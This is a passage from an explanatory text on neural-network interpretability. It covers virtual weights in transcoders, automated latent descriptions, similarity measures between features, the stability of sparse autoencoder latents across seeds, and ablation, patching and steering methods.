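But multiplied weights can also hide a connection. InceptionV1's boundary detectors respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture at a given position therefore excites a boundary detector through some intermediate units and inhibits it through others, and the two effects cancel in the multiplied weights. Similarly, a unit that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) responds to every x except zero, but the multiplied weights from x to the unit sum to 1 − 1 = 0.

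### The contribution of one latent to another

In a transformer, each attention layer and MLP adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers read. MLPs make features hard to trace through the network because they contain many nonlinear neurons, so the effect of one feature on another depends on the rest of the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an SAE latent that becomes active after an MLP because a latent for Polish surnames was active before it. An experiment on one text can establish this, but not whether English surnames would have the same effect or whether Polish surnames would have it in every text.

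Their solution is to replace each MLP with a transcoder. Each transcoder latent has an encoder vector e, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector d, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. If x is the residual stream, the activation of a later latent j is

a_j = ReLU(e_j · x + b_j)

Since x is a sum of earlier outputs, e_j · x splits into one term for each of them. An earlier latent i at the same token contributes

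c = a_i · (d_i · e_j)

The activation a_i varies with the input, but the dot product d_i · e_j is the same for every input because it depends only on the weights. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this dot product a virtual weight. For a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents write to several layers, the paper adds up the decoder vectors for the layers between the two latents before taking the dot product.

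For example, suppose that an earlier latent for surnames has the decoder vector (2, 1), one for computer code has (−1, 1), and a later latent for citations has the encoder vector (1, 0.5) and a bias of −1. The virtual weights are

surnames to citations: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5

code to citations: −1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.5

If the surname latent has an activation of 2 and the code latent an activation of 3, they contribute 5 and −1.5. With the bias, the sum is 2.5, so the citation latent is active. Without the surname, the sum is −2.5 and the citation latent is inactive.

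The same calculation can start from the other end to show what the surname latent feeds. The researcher keeps its decoder vector and takes the dot product with the encoder vector of each later latent:

| Later latent | Encoder vector | Virtual weight from surnames |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Letters | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Arithmetic | (−1, 0) | −2 |

The surname latent excites the citation latent most and the letter latent a little, and it inhibits the arithmetic latent. This forward analysis shows only possible influence, because the surname and arithmetic latents may never be active on the same text.

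An earlier latent can also contribute from a different token, through an attention head. The formula then becomes

c = s · a_i · (W d_i · e_j)

where s is the head's attention score, which sets how much information moves from the earlier token to the later one, and W is a fixed matrix that transforms the information on the way.

### Interpreting a latent without reading its examples

The dot product of a latent's encoder vector with a token's embedding gives the token's direct effect on the latent. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated this effect for every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. For one latent, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames and most of them Polish.

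Dunefsky and colleagues then tested whether weights and contributions were enough to interpret latents chosen at random from the ninth of the model's 12 layers. They could see where a latent was active and which earlier latents contributed, but not the text. For one latent, the main contributions from the current token came from latents for semicolons. Attention brought contributions from a latent for years at the previous token, one for surnames at the token before that, and one for an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the latent responds to semicolons between citations in brackets. When they looked at the examples that activated it most strongly, they found text such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

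Hiding the text prevented the researchers from looking only for causes that fitted the examples. But first-layer latents often respond to a single token, so knowing which are active reveals much of the text. In most of the case studies, they therefore hid this information too. The studies still covered only a handful of latents.

### Descriptions from weights alone

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of analysis with two methods, WeightLens and CircuitLens. WeightLens needs neither a collection of texts nor a language model to write the descriptions. It assumes that a virtual weight is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others.

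WeightLens begins with the first layer and works upwards. For each latent, it calculates the direct effect of every token and keeps the outliers, which lie at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the average, depending on the model. It also finds earlier latents with outlying virtual weights, using a threshold of 3, and adds the tokens from their descriptions to the candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps only those that activate the latent. Finally, it merges different forms of the same word.

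A latent in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the method needs all these steps. The latent responds to "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct effects were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. The latent also had a very large virtual weight from a latent in layer 18, whose strongest tokens were "All", "all" and "ALL". Direct effects alone would have missed "all", and without checking which tokens activate the latent, the three wrong ones would have stayed in the description.

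The weights can also reveal a second cause of activation. A latent in layer 3 had the automated label "snippets of python code using matplotlib" (matplotlib is a software library for drawing graphs). WeightLens found that the token "receptor" had a strong direct effect, and running the model on that token alone activated the latent. Many of the strongly activating examples in the text collection also included "receptor", but the label didn't mention it. If the collection had contained only computer code, the examples would probably not have revealed this cause, but the weights would have been the same.

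WeightLens missed the other half of this latent's behaviour. An earlier latent for words like "plots" and "plotted" had a large virtual weight to the layer 3 latent, which makes sense for code that draws graphs. But those words alone did not activate it, so WeightLens discarded them. WeightLens can only describe latents that respond to particular tokens without context. It found at least one such token for 58.8% of latents in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B.

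### Grouping inputs by what triggered the latent

CircuitLens is for latents that depend on context. It takes 100 texts from across the range of a latent's activations and calculates which earlier latents and attention heads contributed most in each one. It hides the words that neither activated the latent nor contributed much through attention, and then groups texts with similar sets of contributors. If S and T are the sets for two texts, their similarity is

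J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

For example, {surname, year, bracket} and {surname, year, comma} share two of four distinct contributors, so their similarity is 0.5. A language model describes each group from the words that remain visible, then combines the descriptions into one.

Hiding irrelevant words helps when a latent is active on tokens that have little in common. One latent in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was active on many unrelated nouns. The words that contributed through attention included "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the latent responds to things the text has already mentioned.

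Grouping helps with polysemantic latents. For one latent in layer 21, the contributors in one group of texts included latents for arms and for joints, while those in another included latents for dashes and hyphenated phrases. In the anatomical texts, the latent was often active on words like "and", "our" and "the", so it would have been hard to interpret from the highlighted tokens alone.

But the number of groups does not show how many features a latent represents, because it depends on how similar two texts must be to be grouped together. At the setting Golimblevskaia and colleagues used, the texts for a colour latent split into one group about white clothes and another about green or black containers, while a text about a grey mouse fell in neither. A slightly looser setting put all of these texts in one group, which the researchers considered clearer.

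### How the descriptions compare

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared their descriptions with those from MaxAct*, a method in which a language model reads 15 of a latent's 1,000 strongest examples. They used three main scores:

- *Clarity* is high if new texts written from the description activate the latent more than ordinary texts do.
- *Responsiveness* is high if the latent is more active on existing texts that fit the description than on random ones.
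- *Purity* is high if the texts that activate the latent most strongly fit the description.

The table gives averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B. The WeightLens and CircuitLens comparisons used different sets of latents, so their scores are not directly comparable. The CircuitLens descriptions here also use words that the latent helped the model produce.

| Comparison | Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
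|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| | MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| CircuitLens | CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| | CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | CircuitLens with WeightLens, 24 million tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| | MaxAct* | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

WeightLens scored higher than MaxAct* on clarity but lower on purity. Its descriptions usually name something that activates the latent but leave out other causes, especially those that depend on context. When CircuitLens used the same large collection of text as MaxAct*, it scored clearly higher than MaxAct* on clarity, somewhat higher on responsiveness and about the same on purity.

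With about a hundredth of the text, CircuitLens matched MaxAct* on clarity but did worse on the other two scores. Adding tokens from WeightLens recovered part of the difference. The amount of text may not explain all of the drop, because CircuitLens used only strong examples from the large collection but examples of all strengths from the small one.

### Large weights between unrelated features

A large virtual weight can connect two unrelated latents. For a latent that promotes the names of games, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights came from latents with no clear relation to games. The likely cause is superposition, since millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. In the earlier example of three features at angles of 120 degrees, a decoder vector along one feature's direction and an encoder vector along another's have a dot product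 of −0.5, even if the two features never occur together. These accidental connections are called interference.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied how much harm interference does in a single-layer transformer. The model could complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promoted "utions", a token that never followed "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the model's prediction, it made the prediction worse.

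The researchers measured each weight's effectiveness, meaning how much removing the weight changes the model's output probabilities. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When they ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second place and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capitals. Ranking by size did give plausible tokens for a latent that responds to Chinese text, whose largest virtual weights pointed to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters.

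Another way to reduce interference is to weight each connection by how active both latents are on real text. This removes connections between latents that are never active together, but it can also remove real inhibition, because two latents are never active together if one always keeps the other inactive.

### Small weights and missing context

Researchers usually read only the largest weights, and in 2021 Voss and colleagues did not know how much of a network's behaviour depended on the many small ones. Experiments on the single-layer model partly answer this question. Turner and colleagues expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% of these raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 0.01 from roughly 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Most virtual weights therefore matter little, but the remaining 15%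 are still about 50 million, far too many to read one by one.

The contribution formulas also take attention scores as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a language model will probably continue with "Sally". Tracing the contributions shows that the earlier "Sally" produced the prediction, but not that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt".

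Leaving out attention can make even the direct weights misleading. Turner and colleagues studied a latent that was strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text, which suggested that it detected position. But attention carried position information that almost exactly cancelled this effect. Code in the context excited the latent, also through attention, while negative direct weights from other kinds of blank space kept it inactive on those. The direct weight from the line break was positive but small, so a researcher who read only the largest positive weights would have missed what the latent detects.

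Contributions can also come from parts of the model that the transcoder doesn't capture. Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but almost everything they traced on the scrambled words was transcoder error, so they could not tell which features led to the refusal.

Finally, a wrong label for an earlier latent leads to a wrong explanation of later ones. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found a latent that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Based on examples in ordinary text, they first thought it responded to any sum ending in 5. With that label, someone tracing a later latent back to this one would conclude that the model had already worked out the last digit of the sum in general, when it had only recognised one pair of digits. They corrected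 the mistake by testing the latent on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but most features of language can't be tested on a complete set of inputs.

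## Similarity between features

Parallel analysis is the search for features similar to a given one, in the same layer, in another dictionary or in another network. For example, Claude has a latent for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. It would have been easier to label if the researchers had first found a latent for numbers ending in 7 and 8, whose sums also end in 5, because that would have suggested that each latent covers one pair of digits. The search requires a measure of similarity, and the same two units can be similar by one measure and dissimilar by another.

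### Four ways to compare two units

Cosine similarity compares weights. For two weight vectors u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers can compare two units by their input weights or their output weights, which for an SAE latent are the encoder and decoder vectors. Two units can have the same input weights and opposite output weights, so a paper that reports a cosine should specify which vectors it compares.

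Pearson correlation, the usual version, measures how closely two units' activations rise and fall together over a dataset, but a few extreme activations can dominate it. Spearman correlation avoids this by replacing each activation with its rank.

Comparing the units' top examples takes less computation. If two units have 10 of their top 20 examples in common, the two lists together contain 30 different examples, and the overlap is 10/30, or about 0.33. This method ignores all examples ranked below the top 20.

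Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, measured how strongly two units respond to each other's preferred inputs. They split a dataset into blocks and took the input in each block that activated a unit most. They then averaged both units' activations over these inputs, after rescaling each unit to have the same mean and spread. Suppose that a zebra unit averages 6 on its own preferred inputs and a lionfish unit averages 3 on them, which gives the vector (6, 3). On the lionfish unit's preferred inputs, the averages are 3 and 6, which gives (3, 6). The distance between the units is

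d = √((1 − cos) / 2)

where cos is the cosine between the two vectors. It is 0.8 here, so d is about 0.32. If neither unit responded to the other's inputs, the vectors would be (6, 0) and (0, 6), and d would be about 0.71.

This measure has the advantage that researchers can look at the inputs behind it. In ResNet18, the zebra and lionfish classes activated strongly on each other's images, which showed black and white stripes. When no suitable dataset exists, Bykov and colleagues use synthesised images. Their example is a unit that responds to *Star Wars*, which the standard ImageNet photo collection does not cover. Polysemantic units are a problem for all these measures, because a single number averages over several meanings.

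### When the measures disagree

Suppose that x₁ measures how much dog fur a photograph contains and x₂ how much lawn. Unit C has the input weights (1, 0) and unit D has (0.1, 1). Neither has a bias, so C = x₁ and D = 0.1x₁ + x₂. Their cosine is about 0.10, which makes them nearly perpendicular. A researcher records their activations on four photographs:

| Fur x₁ | Lawn x₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
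| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 |

The correlation between C and D is 0.97, because the dogs in these photographs are on lawns. Both units also have the same strongest example, so comparing top examples would make them look like duplicates. Adding a photograph of a dog indoors (4, 0) and one of an empty lawn (0, 4) lowers the correlation to 0.15 but leaves the cosine at 0.10.

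For SAE latents, the disagreement can be complete. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare the cosine of two decoder vectors with the latents' co-activation,

ρ = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²])

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations and E is the average over inputs. They prove that the cosine can be 0 when ρ is 1, and 1 when ρ is 0, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly. For example, suppose a layer's state is always some multiple of (1, 1). An SAE can represent it with one latent along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), which are perpendicular but always active together. Or it can use two latents that both point along (1, 1), one active only on contracts and the other only on recipes.

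They also define a causal similarity, which compares how the output changes when each latent is removed. If the layer affects the output in the same linear way on every input, this equals the latents' co-activation ρ times the cosine between their effects on the output. With a co-activation of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.8, the causal similarity is 0.4. A measure based on effects can therefore depend on the data as much as a correlation does. For example, two latents that promote the same word but never on the same text have a causal similarity of zero.

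### Families that cover a range

Many properties vary along a scale, and networks often have a family of units that each respond to part of it, as InceptionV1's curve detectors do with orientation. Researchers can use gaps in a family to predict units they haven't found yet. If they find curve detectors for every 45 degrees except 135, there is probably one for 135 too. A failed search can also be informative, for example if it reveals that a polysemantic unit covers the missing range along with something else.

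Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a family this way in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model continues text with a fixed line width, where it has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit, so it has to track how many characters are in the current line. Tracing one prediction turned up two latents that seemed to respond to this count, one between about 35 and 55 characters and the other between 45 and 65. They then averaged the activation of every latent at each character count and found ten that rose and fell smoothly at different points along the line. The ranges widened as the count increased, and they overlapped, so two latents were active for most counts.

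The ten latents were also parts of a single structure. The researchers averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. Within those dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve, and the latents' decoder vectors lay at intervals along it. Mixing the two or three neighbouring latents that were active at a given count closely reproduced the points in between. A researcher can therefore describe the same representation as ten latents or as one curve. The curve is simpler, but a researcher must already suspect that the model is counting characters to look for it. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses this structure.

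A linear formula could predict the character count from the activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), although the model doesn't store the count along a single direction. A successful linear prediction is therefore not evidence that a feature has only one dimension. The cosine between two points on the curve was positive for neighbours, negative for points further apart and positive again beyond that. Gurnee and colleagues show that this pattern arises when a curve that would ideally occupy many dimensions has to fit into a few, so a negative cosine between two latents doesn't have to mean that they represent opposites.

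### Days of the week on a circle

When researchers don't know which quantity to look for, they can group latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors. They can often guess an unlabelled latent's label from the others in its group. For example, a latent close to those for Tuesday, Thursday and Friday may well respond to another day, which researchers can check by running the model on a few sentences.

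*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses groups of related latents to search for features that need more than one dimension. A group can also consist of several separate features. Latitude and longitude take up two dimensions together, but if they vary independently, a researcher can treat them as two features. Breeds of dog are also separate features if each has its own direction and only one is present at a time. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of its dimensions splits it in either of these ways. They measure how close a feature comes to being reducible, because real data seldom fit the definition exactly.

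A circle is an example of an irreducible feature. If the seven days of the week lie at equal intervals around it, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. A reading along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and cos 51.4° = 0.62 for both Sunday and Tuesday. A second reading at right angles to the first distinguishes Sunday from Tuesday.

SAEs should represent a circle as a cluster of latents. Latents can't have negative activations, so two of them can't cover every direction in a plane. The sparsity penalty also favours using one latent that points almost the right way over combining two. The SAE therefore learns several latents at different angles, with high cosine similarity between neighbours. For this reason, the procedure was to cluster the decoder vectors, reconstruct the model's activations from one cluster at a time, and look for structure in each reconstruction.

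In GPT-2, this method found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined measure of irreducibility. But Engels and colleagues found few other clusters they could interpret, and did not know whether multi-dimensional features are rare or their method misses most of them.

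On questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only eight, about what guessing would produce. GPT-2 also represents the days in a circle, so having the circle is not enough to calculate with it. In the two larger models, moving a day's representation to another point on the circle changed the answer accordingly.

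Even if the seven days lie on a circle, points on the circle between two days may not represent times between those days. Chris Olah suggested that a model might place midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more thoroughly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much.

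They also moved the representation around the circle in equal steps in an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as it would if the model represented the days as seven separate states. In nearly 33,000 excerpts of ordinary text ending in the name of a day, the representations formed seven clusters with nothing between them. Representing the days still takes more than one dimension, but the arcs connecting them probably don't represent anything. For the character count, the average vectors do fill in the curve.

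### One latent becomes several

Clusters can also form because the dictionary is large. A small SAE may have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate latents for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting. Suvorikova and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the new latents have the same decoder vector as the original, and exactly one of them is active whenever the original would be. If the new latent i accounts for a share mᵢ/m of the original's total squared activation, its co-activation with the original is

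ρᵢ = √(mᵢ/m)

Suppose algebra accounts for 64% and geometry for 36%. Their co-activations with the mathematics latent are then 0.8 and 0.6, but their co-activation with each other is zero. A researcher who looked only at activations would conclude that the algebra and geometry latents have nothing in common, while one who looked only at decoder vectors would take them for duplicates. Using both measures reveals the split, because the two latents have the same direction but activate on different inputs.

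In real dictionaries, the directions usually differ somewhat, and the new latents may not cover everything that activated the original. Feature absorption, described earlier, leaves gaps where a specific latent activates instead of the general one. Latents can also split in surprising ways. In larger dictionaries, the character-counting latents partly split by line width, so some responded to a combination of count and width. Smith worried about this kind of split in his example of coloured shapes.

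Splitting makes it hard to say how many features a model has. It also means that a latent missing from a larger dictionary may still be represented there by several latents.

### Neurons that recur across networks

If several networks trained from different random starting points all develop a curve detector, the detector is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* that features are universal, meaning that similar ones form in many networks. If they are right, researchers could use this recurrence to help decide which units to study.

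Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on single neurons. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. They then calculated the correlation between every neuron in one copy and every neuron in the others, and kept each neuron's best match in each of the other copies.

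The best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high even if no neuron has a real counterpart. To correct for this, the researchers also looked for each neuron's best match among random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. These mixtures contain much the same information but don't correspond to individual neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its average best match with real neurons minus its average best match with mixtures. For example, a neuron with averages of 0.75 and 0.2 has an excess correlation of 0.55.

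In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The researchers chose the 0.5 threshold and say that no principled one exists. Neurons above it were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of a unit that detects one specific thing, and most had a clear interpretation. They also fell into families, such as neurons for single letters of the alphabet, for positions in the text and for medical writing. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that such neurons appear early in training and mostly persist, and that removing them changes the model's predictions far more than removing other neurons.

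The result supports using recurrence to find interpretable neurons, but it doesn't show that the other 95% or more of neurons represent nothing. If features lie in superposition, two networks can learn the same features but distribute them over their neurons differently, and then no neuron would have a counterpart in the other network. SAEs are supposed to undo this mixing, so their latents should recur more often.

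### Dictionaries from different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) made the test as easy as possible for SAEs by training two on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order and only the random seed changed. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and an algorithm paired the latents of one with those of the other to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

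The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents by this criterion. A larger pair trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the others.

The latents without a partner were harder to interpret on average, but many had accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on a detection test, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. Smith had asked in 2024 whether larger SAEs would settle on one stable set of features, but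 Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger SAEs.

A year later, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. With so many, they could estimate how often each latent reappears:

p = (number of other SAEs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. These figures look better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but they aren't directly comparable, because the dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder vectors had to match.

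The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones. The unstable latents also mattered less to the reconstruction. Removing stable latents damaged the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Yet different SAEs placed their unstable latents in much the same region of the activation space, so these latents were not simply noise. The region had fewer dimensions than the one the stable latents occupied. Within such a region, many different sets of directions can represent the same activations. For instance, one SAE might have a latent along (1, 1, 1), while another has three latents along the axes. The three latents together reproduce (1, 1, 1) exactly, but the cosine between it and each axis is only 1/√3, or 0.58, which is below the threshold.

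Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features shared a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into few dimensions is enough to make latents unstable, though some unstable latents in GPT-2 may have other causes.

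### Matching a latent to several others

These results suggest that pairing each latent with one partner underestimates what two dictionaries have in common. Suvorikova and colleagues let one latent correspond to several, in different proportions. Each latent gets a weight equal to its share of the total squared activation in its dictionary. An algorithm then transfers the weight of one dictionary to the other, with a penalty of 2(1 − ρ) per unit of weight, and searches for a transfer with a low total penalty. In the ideal split above, 64% of the mathematics latent's weight would go to algebra and 36% to geometry.

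The correspondence can be unequal. In two SAEs for a very small language model, a pair of latents responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, 98.75% of one latent's weight went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the weight the other received. The first latent seems to do part of what the second does. Across six larger combinations of model and dictionary size, the weakest latents, which held 10% of the activation, accounted for 28–40% of the total cost, while the strongest, which held half the activation, accounted for 16–29%. This agrees with the other studies, in which rarely active latents were less likely to recur.

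Combining latents also helps transfer an explanation from one dictionary to another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested this with attribution graphs, which record how much each latent contributes to later ones. Pairing latents one to one between seeds scored 0.22, where 1 is a perfect copy. Allowing up to two latents for each original one raised the score to 0.34, and allowing up to 32 raised it to 0.57, but an explanation that needs 32 latents in place of one is much less simple.

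A fixed cosine threshold can also reject good matches. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a latent whose closest counterparts in two other dictionaries had cosines of 0.65 and 0.79 with it, although all three latents were most active on the same kind of text. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the first match and accept the second.

### Similarity without a shared feature

Two units can also be similar for reasons unrelated to the features in their labels. One reason is correlated data, as with the dogs on lawns. Bykov and colleagues found an example in ResNet18, where the units for the classes "broom" and "safe" responded strongly to some of the same images, which had watermarks. The similarity was real and useful to know about, but a researcher who saw only the similarity score might have looked for something that brooms and safes have in common. Repeating the comparison on a dataset without the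 suspected cause would show how much of the similarity remains.

Two features can also have a high cosine similarity because one direction dominates every vector in the layer. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but their cosine is 0 without the shared first entry. Researchers should therefore subtract the average vector before comparing directions taken from activations, and compare each pair with other pairs from the same layer. Randomly drawn vectors are too easy a baseline, because trained vectors can exceed their similarity if the layer uses some directions much more than others. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, a random direction's best match among 16,384 others has a cosine of only about 0.14.

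Training can also create similarity. Paulo and Belrose cite a 2024 study that matched latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2. They learned from the team behind those SAEs that all of them had started from the same random seed, so part of the agreement may come from the shared starting point. A test of recurrence needs independent seeds, and even then the training objective affects the result. In experiments on GPT-2, SAEs with an ordinary ReLU and a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, while TopK SAEs had about 10%. But the ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs. A dictionary that recurs across seeds can therefore still leave out part of what the model represents.

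Running the same analysis on an untrained network shows whether a similarity depends on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. Recurrence therefore helped distinguish the trained network from the random one, which automatic descriptions failed to do in the work of Heap and colleagues. Recurrence does not prove that a label is right, however, since five networks trained on photographs of dogs on lawns could all develop the same lawn detector, which could be mislabelled as a dog detector.

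Recurrence also doesn't show that two matching units do the same thing. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched latents have a high decoder cosine and how many also pass a test of whether removing them has the same effect on the output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share that passed was higher in layer 11 than in layer 6.

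## What changes when a feature is removed or amplified

Two latents can point in nearly the same direction and still affect the output differently. To find out what a unit does, a researcher changes its activation, lets the later layers run on the new value, and records how the output changes. If m is the chosen output, such as a language model's score for one word, the effect of replacing the activation a with a′ on an input x is

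effect = m(x, a) − m(x, a′)

Researchers usually average the effect over many inputs. In the small network from the first worked example, setting B to zero has an effect of 3 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, 0). The result depends on the researcher's choice of replacement value, output and inputs.

### Zero, average and random replacements

*Zero ablation* sets the unit's activation to 0, to test what the network would do if the unit were never active. Most SAE latents are inactive on most inputs, so zero is a normal value for them. But if a neuron's activation always lies between 8 and 10, the later layers never receive a zero from it in normal use.

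*Mean ablation* replaces a unit's activation with its average over a dataset. This keeps the unit at its typical level and tests whether the output depends on how the activation varies between inputs. The neuron above would be set to about 9. An average can be unnatural too. If a unit's activation is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the other half, its average of 5 never occurs.

*Resample ablation* replaces the unit's activation with its activation on another randomly chosen input, and averages the effect over many draws. It tests whether the activation has to match the current input. Every replacement value is one the unit produces, though usually in a different context. For the unit that is always at 0 or 10, half of the draws leave it unchanged when it is active, so the average effect on those inputs is half that of zero ablation. When it is inactive, zero ablation does nothing, but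 half of the draws switch it on.

Mean ablation can do more damage than zero ablation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed increasing numbers of channels from image classifiers. Accuracy fell further when they replaced the activations with averages than with zeros.

### Patching from another input

*Activation patching* takes the replacement value from another input, usually one that differs from the original in a single respect. For example, a language model may continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". *Noising* copies a unit's activation from the run on "The parent" into the run on "The parents". If the model no longer prefers "are", the original activation was necessary for that preference. *Denoising* copies the unit's activation from the run on "The parents" into the run on "The parent". If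 the model now prefers "are", the copied activation was sufficient to change the answer in that run.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose that A and B are both 1 on the original input and 0 on the altered one:

| Output | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone | Conclusion about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(A, B) | Falls from 1 to 0 | Stays at 0 | Necessary but not sufficient |
| max(A, B) | Stays at 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 | Sufficient but not necessary |

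*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations, and recommends using a range of altered prompts because each gives different information. A patch can only test what differs between its two inputs. A unit that responds to family members may have the same activation on "parent" and "parents", so patching it would change nothing even if the model's output depended on it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, reserves zero ablation for cases where no suitable pair of inputs is available.

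### Steering and the size of an intervention

*Steering* raises or lowers a unit's activation to test whether the unit can produce or suppress a behaviour. For a direction d, the researcher replaces the layer's state h with h + αd and varies the strength α. Unlike ablation, steering can reveal an effect on inputs where the unit is normally inactive.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) is an early study of a network that generates pictures of churches. Units in an image generator act before the picture exists, so they can't detect anything in it. Setting 20 tree units to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added a door where there had been a window, but not on a tree or in the sky, which shows that a unit's effect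 depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

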